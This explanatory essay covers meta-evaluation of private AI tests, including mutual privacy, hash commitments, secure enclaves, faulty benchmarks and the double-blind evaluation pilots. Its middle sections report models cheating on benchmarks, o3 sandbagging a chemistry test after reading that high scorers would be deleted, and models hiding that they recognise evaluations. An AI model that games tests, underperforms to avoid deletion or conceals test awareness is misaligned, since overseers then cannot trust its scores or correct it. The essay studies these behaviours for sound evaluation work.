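# Meta-evaluation: checking that private AI evaluations measure what they declare

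## What is a meta-evaluation, and who needs one?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies, governments and independent auditors use evaluations to decide, for example, whether a model would give real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Many evaluations are private, meaning their authors hide the questions, the code that runs them, or both. A meta-evaluation checks whether the hidden material in a private evaluation does what its author declares and nothing else.

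Suppose a government institute has written 500 questions on laboratory biology and wants to test a company's newest model with them. The institute won't show the company the questions, and the company won't hand over the model. They find a way to run the test anyway, and the institute announces that the model is too capable to release. Because the company has never seen the questions, it can't tell whether they were badly chosen, or whether a few were designed to extract trade secrets rather than test biology. The institute, in turn, can't tell whether the company supplied the real model.

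Cases much like this already exist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on Biology QA, a privately developed question set. Human experts average 38 percent on it, and since 2024 some models have scored higher than biology PhD holders. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reports a test in which both sides kept their material secret. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts, which no model had processed before, came from a reserve held back from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered chemical and biological hazards, among other topics. Both sides put their material in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer with encrypted memory, and staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, graded the answers. The pilot was about secrecy and did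 not examine whether the prompts measured the hazards well. AVERI also accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code.

### The parts of an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for writing evaluations, divides a test into datasets, solvers and scorers. Its introductory example tests whether a model can keep track of what people in a story believe. The dataset pairs each short story with a correct answer. In one story, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, so the correct answer is that she will look in the pantry. The solver is the code that presents the story and, in this example, has the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. The scorer passes the final answer to a second model, which grades it against the correct answer. Scorers also combine the individual grades into an overall figure.

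The biology test has the same parts: the items (the 500 questions), the code that presents them, the rule that scores each answer, the rule that combines the 500 scores into one result, and the output that outsiders see, which may be only "above the threshold" or "below the threshold". Changing any part can change what the result means. Removing the self-criticism step from the story test, for example, would leave the stories and the grading as they were, but the number would then describe how well the model does without criticizing its own work.

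A meta-evaluation involves three roles. The evaluator writes or supplies the test, the model owner supplies the model, and the checker carries out the meta-evaluation. The checker may be the model owner, a rival state or a neutral body. The checker works from the evaluator's declaration, a written statement of what the test measures, how it is built and what it outputs.

### Where the term comes from

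The term "meta-evaluation" in this sense comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. The report defines meta-evaluations as techniques for demonstrating that private evaluation code and data accomplish their declared goal and not some other, secret one. Showing that there is no secret goal is the harder part, because it means proving a negative about code and data that the checker can't read.

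Harack and colleagues concede that meta-evaluations may never be perfect, and that when the checks are open standards, adversaries can "teach to the test" by building a bad evaluation that passes them. They still expect meta-evaluations to make falsified evaluations "much harder to create", but they report no trial of this. Their Appendix F lists five approaches: neutral third parties, public checks, comparison among many parties' private tests, swapping hidden parts for open ones, and checks revealed only after the evaluator has committed to its test. They leave a robust solution beyond the report's scope.

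The term "meta-evaluation" is older than its use here. In programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes and policies work, it means a review of an evaluation's quality. In language technology, it usually means measuring how closely an automatic metric, such as a score for machine translations, agrees with human judgement.

The 2025 report uses different names, Prover and Verifier. The Prover tries to show that it follows an agreement, and the Verifier examines the evidence. In an ordinary test of a model, the model owner is the Prover. But Harack and colleagues give an example in which a Verifier slips in material that tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns about a weakness in the other side's forces. Here the model owner has grounds for suspicion, and the party that brought the test must show that it measures what they declared.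 The roles have swapped, and the appendix calls the party that submits an evaluation the Prover. "Evaluator" and "model owner" avoid this confusion because they name who supplied what, and so stay the same whether the model or the evaluation is being examined.

### Why neither side will show its material

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the standoff into set notation. Let $M$ be the model owner and $E$ the evaluator, and let $I_M$ and $I_E$ be the information that each of them holds. Each has a private set, $P_M \subset I_M$ and $P_E \subset I_E$, which it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, the things it may demand from the other for the evaluation to go ahead, so $R_E \subset I_M$ and $R_M \subset I_E$. There is a privacy problem if one side requires something that the other keeps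 private, and a mutual privacy problem if this happens in both directions:

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset.$$

(The paper's gloss in words on $P_M \cap R_E$ has the parties the wrong way round. By its own definitions, a non-empty overlap there means that the evaluator requires something the model owner wants to hide.)

In the biology case, $P_M$ contains the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its architecture, its training data and the details of its safeguards. $R_E$ contains proof of which version of the model is answering. It probably also contains access to a version without safeguards, since a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will look less capable than it is. Owners restrict access to such versions, so this is the first overlap between $P_M$ and $R_E$.

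It is less obvious that the company needs $P_E$, which contains the questions and the scoring method. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a kind of information, and their $R_M$ consists of assurances that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and securely handles whatever it learns. They grant that the company may have no explicit need to read the questions. It may still end up demanding to read them, because that is the obvious way to get those assurances. Harack and colleagues expect a further demand for assurance that the tests aim at their declared purpose.

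A meta-evaluation would fill this gap. If the company could get good evidence, without reading the 500 questions, that they concern only biology, then the questions could drop out of $R_M$. The overlap $P_E \cap R_M$ would shrink, perhaps to nothing.

The company has commercial and security reasons for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues cite training costs in the tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced models of the time, and anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying those costs. Competitors could also use details of the architecture and training methods, and a description of the safeguards could help people get around them.

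The evaluator's reasons get less attention. One is contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. A high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. Trask and colleagues cite evidence of such leakage for roughly half of 31 models that other researchers examined. Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Outside evaluators normally reach a proprietary model through an online interface that its owner runs. The owner receives every question in readable form, and evaluators have to take its word that it keeps no copy. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, responded by setting aside a "semi-private" set of puzzles for commercial models and withholding their fully private set from those models.

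Hiding the questions while publishing the scoring method doesn't quite solve this. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier scored only on its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. An owner who knows this can raise that rate by sacrificing everything else, in the extreme case by having the classifier flag every case. For some subjects, the questions themselves are also dangerous. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of a model's insight into biological weapons may have to contain such knowledge.

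Bucknall and colleagues discuss two arguments for making evaluations more open. The first, which they call compelling, is that the public has an interest in scrutinising the tests. The second is that a model owner who knows the method can help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said after one outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that secrecy should be proportionate to the sensitivity of the subject, and that deeper access to the model would give auditors many of the benefits of collaboration without the loss of independence. These replies seem right but incomplete. Openness is probably better for a general knowledge quiz, but it isn't for the biology test, and people who can't see that test still have to decide how far to believe it.

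The model owner most obviously needs a meta-evaluation. External evaluations currently rest on voluntary agreements, as Bucknall and colleagues note, so an owner who dislikes the terms can protect itself by refusing to take part. A legal duty to submit to testing would remove that option. An honest evaluator also needs a meta-evaluation if it wants anybody to act on its results. Under a treaty, a state would be both model owner and evaluator. Harack and colleagues advise states to build their own evaluation suites and keep at least part of them secret, so each state would be defending its own hidden tests while worrying about everyone else's.

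### Three separate questions

Someone who doubts the result of the biology test could be doubting quite different things:

1. Did the agreed code run on the agreed model?
2. Does the code, together with its data, do only what the declaration says?
3. Does the score reflect the property that the declaration names?

Checking that the agreed code ran on the agreed model means identifying both. A computer's operator could claim to run one program, run another, and send back false results. Trask and colleagues call protection against this "veracity". The model owner has a motive for a similar trick, since it could submit a cautious version of the model for testing and sell a more useful one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that whatever the rule, much of the work of verification is the same and consists of identifying which models, data and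 code somebody used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could show that a test ran against the relevant model, while hiding the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer.

The basic tool for showing that a secret file hasn't changed is the cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and a small change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence gives a string that begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to find two files that share a string.

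This lets the institute commit to its questions without revealing them. Before the test, it computes the hash of its question file and sends the hash to the company. If a dispute arises later, the institute shows the file to a neutral reviewer, who computes the hash again. A match means that this is exactly the file the institute committed to. If the content is easy to guess, the institute should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file held only a one-letter answer, the company could hash A, B, C and D and see which result matches.

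The institute can also commit to each of its 500 questions separately and let the checker pick a few to see. Harack and colleagues describe this as a way to verify a large body of data while revealing a very small part of it. It finds common problems more reliably than rare ones. If the checker opens 10 questions at random and 25 of the 500 are off the declared subject, the chance of opening at least one of them is about 40 percent. If there is only one planted question, such as the camouflage question, the chance is 2 percent. The 10 opened questions are also no longer secret from the checker.

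A commitment does not show that the code and data do only what the declaration says, because the institute can commit to a dishonest test as easily as to an honest one. Trask and colleagues encounter this problem with programs. An enclave can prove which software it is running, but if part of that software is a black box, that part might copy the other side's data and send it out. Their remedy is to let each party hide portions of its code if those portions use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. In the Gemini pilot they did not manage this for all of the code. The remedy is sensible for leaks through the program, but it does not address what the test data can reveal. A question about camouflage needs exactly the same operations as a question about bacteria, and what it reveals can leave the enclave legitimately as part of the reported score.

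The remaining question is whether the score reflects the declared property, which testing researchers call construct validity. An evaluation can fail on this point even when everyone acts in good faith. If the 500 questions are declared to measure a model's ability to help with weapons work but test textbook facts, a high score is weak evidence of that ability. AISI cautions, after reporting its Biology QA results, that knowledge alone is far from sufficient. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction for treaties. States might robustly verify that a model scores below some limit on a risk evaluation, but they would still need a separate analysis of whether that limit addresses the danger that led them to write the rule.

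## How can an AI evaluation measure something other than what it declares?

An evaluator can make honest mistakes. The tested model can behave in ways that break the link between its score and its abilities. And an evaluator may want the test to do something that the declaration omits. Some notation makes it easier to compare what each of these does to a score. Suppose a model can really do the declared task on a fraction $p$ of the items. Let $f$ be the share of those items for which it gets no credit anyway, and $g$ the share of the other items for which it gets credit it hasn't earned. The score is then

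$$s = p(1-f) + (1-p)g.$$

In a sound test, $f$ and $g$ are close to zero and the score is close to $p$. If a model can do 70 percent of the tasks, and the test denies it credit for a fifth of those and gives it no undeserved credit, it scores 56 percent. The formula assumes that the items are a fair sample of what the declaration names, but they may not be.

### Honest faults

Programming benchmarks give the best evidence about unintentional faults, because outsiders can read many of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from bug reports in open-source Python software. The model receives a report and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix. It succeeds if the fix passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024. Software engineers had first reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, three engineers to each, and thrown out the ones they thought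 faulty.

Many faulty problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems. They found material faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the repair that a correct solution didn't need. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never asked for. The remaining seven had other faults.

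The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were those that o3, one of its earlier models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it as applying to the whole benchmark. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so selecting problems this way favours those with that fault. For the full 500 problems, the audit establishes only that at least 82, or 16.4 percent, are faulty, because it did not examine the other 362. The selection also tends to miss problems whose tests are so loose that wrong repairs pass, since o3 would probably have "solved" them every time. The audit therefore provides a good deal of evidence about $f$ and very little about $g$.

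Even a 16.4 percent share of faulty problems matters near the top of the scale. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6 percent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. Small differences between leading models could easily have come from the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one of them its reasoning used remembered details of the real repair, an effect of contamination.

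OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4 percent). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their judgements gave a total of 249 (34.1 percent). Both percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, but they leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

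This time the auditors also found tests that were too loose. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1 percent. The top scores also suggest that some tests were too loose. The best pass rate had reached 80.3 percent, or about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks lie outside the 200 that the agents' review counted as broken, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, the minimum would be 105. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses at an unstated requirement, remembered solutions, or incomplete repairs that the tests let through, but the pass rate can't be used to tell them apart.

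FrontierMath is closer to the private evaluations that a meta-evaluation would have to check, because only 12 of its 338 problems are public. It is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath*. They said that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected edition in June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350.

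The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the set had grown between them and the review methods differed. Still, an evaluator evidently can hire experts, have every item reviewed, and publish in good faith an error rate that is wrong by a large factor. Hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could have corrected it, because almost no one else could see the problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

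The correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements. This would be expected if the answer key had been rejecting correct answers from every model. The similar rankings are reassuring for someone who wants to know which model is better at mathematics, but much less so for someone who needs to know whether a model's score exceeds a threshold. If the institute with the biology test blocks the release of any model that scores above 60 percent, a fault that lowers every score by ten points lets through models that the rule should have stopped, even if the models are ranked correctly.

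### Effects of the tested model

A sound set of questions can still produce a misleading score if the model gets credit in a way the evaluator didn't intend. This happens mostly in agent evaluations, where the model works through a task in many steps and can run code or search the internet. In a November 2025 account, NIST, the US standards agency, treats this as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule. That definition seems right for judging a measurement, because if a model finds the answers on the internet, its score no longer measures whether it can work them out.

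NIST collects several examples from other evaluators. Scale AI, a company that tests models, found that some models looked up benchmark answers online, and performance fell by about 15 percent when the company blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. On an impossible task $p$ is zero, so the score equals $g$ and measures false credit directly, although a model may cheat less often when an honest solution is available.

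Evaluators don't always notice cheating when it happens. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations and found that some models had successfully cheated on coding and cybersecurity benchmarks. Loopholes also distort comparisons, because models that exploit them gain an advantage over models that stick to the intended task.

How much this can matter depends on the scoring rule, as an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed in June 2026. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, was estimating the model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested in the same basic agent set-up. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

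| How METR treats a detected cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, though both come from the same attempts by the same model on the same tasks. Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheats as failures assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for a different skill. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for an estimate of this size. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend and on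 other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

The same effect was smaller for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for it was roughly 13 hours and fell to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes achieved through shortcuts.

Refusals lower a model's score on a capability test but improve it on a test of how safely the model behaves, so an evaluator has to know which kind of test it is running. OpenAI recommends that reports state how many samples refusals affected.

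A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave o3 a chemistry test and a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 in a scenario where high scores might lead to the removal of knowledge from the model or block its release, and the model still answered almost everything correctly. However, OpenAI notes that in 52 percent of those samples the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test. This makes the good result harder to interpret, because a model that suspects its honesty is being tested might behave better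 than it otherwise would.

The owner can also make a model underperform. Harack and colleagues describe a model whose owner has locked its dangerous abilities behind a password. Without the password the abilities don't appear, and ordinary efforts to draw them out may fail because the locked model shows no sign that they exist. Harack and colleagues conclude that a capability score is always a lower bound on what a model can do, which is right for refusals and sandbagging but not for cheating, because unearned credit can raise the score above the model's real ability. METR's figure of over 270 hours may be an example.

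Sandbagging usually depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers can measure how this awareness affects behaviour if they can edit the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports such an experiment on o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted similar passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An evaluator who ran only the unedited test would have seen little more than half the misbehaviour that occurred with the passages removed.

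A model's written reasoning does not always reveal that it knows it is being evaluated. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview, where methods that examine the model's internal states found signs of this awareness in 6.5 percent of cases, but the model mentioned it in its written reasoning in only 0.8 percent. O'Brien cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for the previous model, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. According to the cybersecurity news outlet CyberScoop, the institute can currently detect cheating with a mix of human review and AI monitoring, but warns that this may not last. METR says it might become more concerned if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, since they might have learned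 to evade detection.

### Hidden purposes

So far we have assumed that the evaluator wants the right answer. An evaluator with a hidden purpose may accept a wrong answer, or may care about something the reported score doesn't reflect.

Harack and colleagues give an example in which an evaluation is used for spying. Suppose a treaty allows one state to test another's image-recognition model, and the declared aim is to measure how well the model identifies vehicles. The testing state prepares 500 images and secretly includes among them five images of its own tanks painted in a new camouflage pattern, to learn whether its rival's systems would miss them in war. These five images can change the declared score by at most one percentage point, so the score is accurate for practical purposes, and anyone who compared it with the results of other vehicle tests would find nothing odd.

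The evaluator still needs to extract the answer, which is easy if it receives a result for each image. If it receives only a total for all 500 images, it can't isolate the results for the five it cares about unless it also writes the scoring rule and gives those five enough weight to decide the outcome. Limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" means each run can reveal only one yes-or-no answer, but an evaluator that controls the hidden scoring rule can still choose the question.

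Evaluations can expose commercial secrets in much the same way. Harack and colleagues imagine an evaluation that checks whether a developer's training code uses a particular algorithm. Each check like this reveals a fact about how the developer works, so a suite of them could reveal quite a lot. Each might also have a legitimate regulatory reason, which makes it hard to tell inspection from espionage by reading the evaluation's code alone.

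An evaluator may want a lenient test to clear its own side, as when a state must certify its own models under a treaty. If the test looks for dangerous capabilities, a low score is the favourable result, so a lenient test is one on which the model does badly. The evaluator can lower the score without changing the questions, by withholding a useful tool or stopping the model early. According to OpenAI, in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million tokens would report the same score whether it wanted to save money or protect a national champion.

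A test can understate a model's quality if whoever supplies it gains from a low score. In *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) consider a sale in which the buyer supplies the test and pays less for an AI model that scores lower. If the buyer can examine the model beforehand, it can look for weak points and build the test around them. They propose a cryptographic method that computes the score without showing the model to the buyer or the test to the seller, so the buyer can't tailor the test to one seller's model. They acknowledge that the buyer can still write a test that is too hard for every seller's model, and they leave ways of checking that a test is "truthful" to further study.

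Their paper also contains a short proof about sellers, which shows that for any finite test on an unlimited range of inputs, some model answers every test item correctly and everything else wrongly. A buyer can similarly choose a test that misrepresents a model. If a model answers 95 percent of a pool of 10,000 questions correctly, a buyer who knows which 500 it gets wrong can assemble them into a test on which it scores zero. Every question would be on the declared subject, and every answer would be graded correctly. A checker who opened a few questions would find nothing to object to, because the dishonesty lies in how the buyer chose them.

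Hiding the model during the test also gives weaker protection if the model is already on sale, because the evaluator can buy access, ask it thousands of questions and collect the ones it gets wrong. If a high score counts against the model, as in a test for dangerous knowledge, an evaluator who wanted to hurt a rival would instead collect questions that the model answers well. For example, the evaluator could use textbook biology questions in a test declared to measure help with weapons.

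There seems to be no publicly documented case of an author deliberately falsifying a private AI evaluation. The camouflage test and the dishonest buyer are hypothetical. Buchsbaum and colleagues start from a scandal in which the tested party, Volkswagen, cheated by building diesel cars that ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. The lack of known cases is only a weak reason not to assume bad faith, because few people can look inside a private evaluation, and those who can are often bound to secrecy.

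Conflicts of interest are easier to find. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and its own models are tested on it. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. METR needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its account of GPT-5.6 Sol. It says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but also that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. These circumstances are ordinary and don't indicate falsification, but a suspicious reader would want a way to check the results.

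### Why the score can't identify the cause

Suppose a model scores 60 percent on the biology test. It may be able to answer 60 percent of the questions, with no scoring errors either way. It may be able to answer 80 percent but have lost credit for a quarter of those, since $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. Or it may be able to answer only 40 percent but have gained unearned credit on a third of the rest, since $0.4 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.6$. The score depends on three unknowns (the model's ability, the rate of lost credit and the rate of unearned credit), so a checker who has only the score can't tell which case is true.

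Knowing $f$ and $g$ wouldn't be enough to tell whether an evaluation has a hidden purpose either. If a model lost credit for a quarter of what it could do, the answer key might contain honest mistakes, as FrontierMath's did. The model might also have refused those questions or answered them wrongly on purpose, or the institute might have written an unreasonably strict key to make the model look harmless. If the hidden purpose is reconnaissance, $f$ and $g$ can both be close to zero.

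Reviewers can distinguish some of these causes by reading transcripts, the full records of what the model was asked and what it did. METR could calculate three different time horizons only because it had identified which successes involved cheating. CAISI points out that reviewing transcripts can also expose plain faults in the tools or tasks. But the transcripts of a private evaluation contain the evaluator's questions and the model's reasoning, which are among what the two sides most want to hide. Transcripts also don't record anyone's motives. If a test rejects a good repair because it requires a function name that the task never stated, the transcript is the same whether the test's author was careless or wanted the model to fail.

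## What do secure hardware and cryptographic proofs show about a hidden evaluation?

A company that can't read the biology test can still get good evidence about what happened when the institute ran it. The evidence can come from a secure enclave, which keeps even a computer's operator from watching or altering a computation. It can also come from a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it. Enclaves need much less computation, and outside evaluators have already used them to test a commercial AI model.

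### How an enclave works

If the company and the institute rent a machine from a cloud provider, the provider can normally read everything in the machine's memory or secretly run a different program. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave guards against both.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' public keys. A valid signature therefore shows that a message came from a genuine chip, as long as the secret numbers haven't leaked and the manufacturer has kept its own keys secure.

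Each time an enclave starts, the chip also makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who broke into the data centre and removed the memory would get only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

The company and the institute also need to know which software is running. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program. The chip puts these hashes, called measurements, in a signed report called an attestation.

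A measurement is a hash, so the company can't tell from it alone what the software does. The developers publish the source code, and anyone can compile it and hash the result. If the hash matches the one in the attestation, the enclave is running that code. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that compiling the same code always produces the same file. The company can have someone it trusts compile the code. Every honest person who does so gets the same hash, so one published mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

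Both sides make these checks before they send anything secret. Each supplies a fresh random number and looks for it in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. Only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with this key, so if the company's encrypted model went to the wrong machine, that machine couldn't decrypt it.

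The published software has to be safe as well as genuine. If the operating system allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the evaluation program after the chip had signed its report. Enclave operating systems therefore leave out remote login, along with support for keyboards and screens. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt at once if an advanced model tampered with its own test. That would require measuring the software throughout the run, because a measurement at start-up can't detect later changes.

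Even when every check succeeds, outsiders still have to trust the processor's maker, such as Intel or AMD, because the lowest layers of software on the chip are closed source and outsiders can't rebuild them. The cloud provider and the manufacturer could also defeat the enclave by colluding. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Attestable Audits* that researchers have published attacks on enclaves, some of them physical.

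A company and an institute in friendly countries may accept these risks, but rival states probably wouldn't, especially if one of them had legal power over the chipmaker. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes an alternative for them, in which an open-source processor sits beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure and controls what goes in and out. Opening the enclosure would wipe the keys. The proposal would also require the parties to monitor the supply chain, and its designers say several technical problems remain unsolved.

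### Sharing an enclave with someone you distrust

In a classic cryptography puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can do this with an enclave. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs the richer person's name and deletes everything else. One of them starts the enclave, and both check the attestation before sending their balances. In an AI evaluation, the company's model and the institute's questions take the place of the balances.

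The millionaires can both read the whole program, but the company and the institute may not be able to, because each must supply code that may contain trade secrets. The company's code runs its model, and the institute's code asks and grades the questions. Trask and colleagues address this problem with their list of approved operations.

The method works because secret code usually consists of ordinary parts. A model written with PyTorch, a public library for building neural networks, is a long series of calls to public functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. The secret is how the company has arranged those calls. The company can therefore show the institute its code with the sensitive passages blacked out, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those passages call only functions on an agreed list. The institute can then be fairly confident that the hidden code isn't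 copying its questions, without learning how the model works. The institute can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

The list of permitted functions restricts what hidden code can send but hardly restricts what it can calculate. Any useful list has to include addition and multiplication. Hidden grading code could use them to give one question a hundred times the weight of any other, and the check would still find only permitted functions.

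PySyft, a program made by the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the exchange. One party starts and pays for the enclave, and can switch it off but has no other privileges. Each party can first upload a mock version of its material, in the right format but with invented content, so that the other can write code that will work with the real version. They then upload the real material, review each other's code and approve it. The enclave runs only code that both have approved, and sends the result to one or both parties, as agreed beforehand.

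### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal using only public material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old language model that anyone can download, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. Agreeing on the test, approving it and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

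During the rehearsal, Anthropic could also see part of the evaluation, because it could read the code that the institute used to put questions to the model, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025). The researcher who proposed the test could see the model's full architecture. This is consistent with the argument by Bucknall and colleagues (2025) that existing methods did too little to protect mutual privacy, especially the evaluator's. Beers and Toner were more optimistic and concluded that companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. That conclusion seems premature for advanced language models, because the trial used a public model, five public questions and code that Anthropic could read.

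On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that used real secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the unused AILuminate prompts, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts, written to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. The AVERI test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single NVIDIA H100, a chip used to run AI models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

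The technical paper and the announcements by Google and OpenMined are evidence that the procedure can work with a commercial model. They don't help anyone judge how safe Gemini is, because they include no scores.

Trask and colleagues report three weaknesses in the pilot. Some of Google's code was not inspected because it included proprietary functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody else can reproduce individual builds because they use private signing keys. The pilot also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

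These weaknesses matter more because the cloud provider belonged to the same company as the model, and AVERI was trying to hide its prompts from that company. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider colludes with the chip's manufacturer. Isaac and colleagues' claim that Google cannot see the test prompts therefore depends partly on Google's honesty. There is no sign that Google looked, and the arrangement was still a large improvement on sending the prompts in readable form through Google's ordinary interface. A future pilot could copy the 2024 rehearsal, in which the attestation services were run by Microsoft and NVIDIA, neither of which owned the model or the questions.

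Google also had to trust AVERI and MLCommons about the prompts. MLCommons working groups had defined the hazards, and suppliers had written the prompts under strict confidentiality agreements. This process probably gave Google good reason to think the prompts covered what MLCommons said they did, but the enclave provided no further evidence of that.

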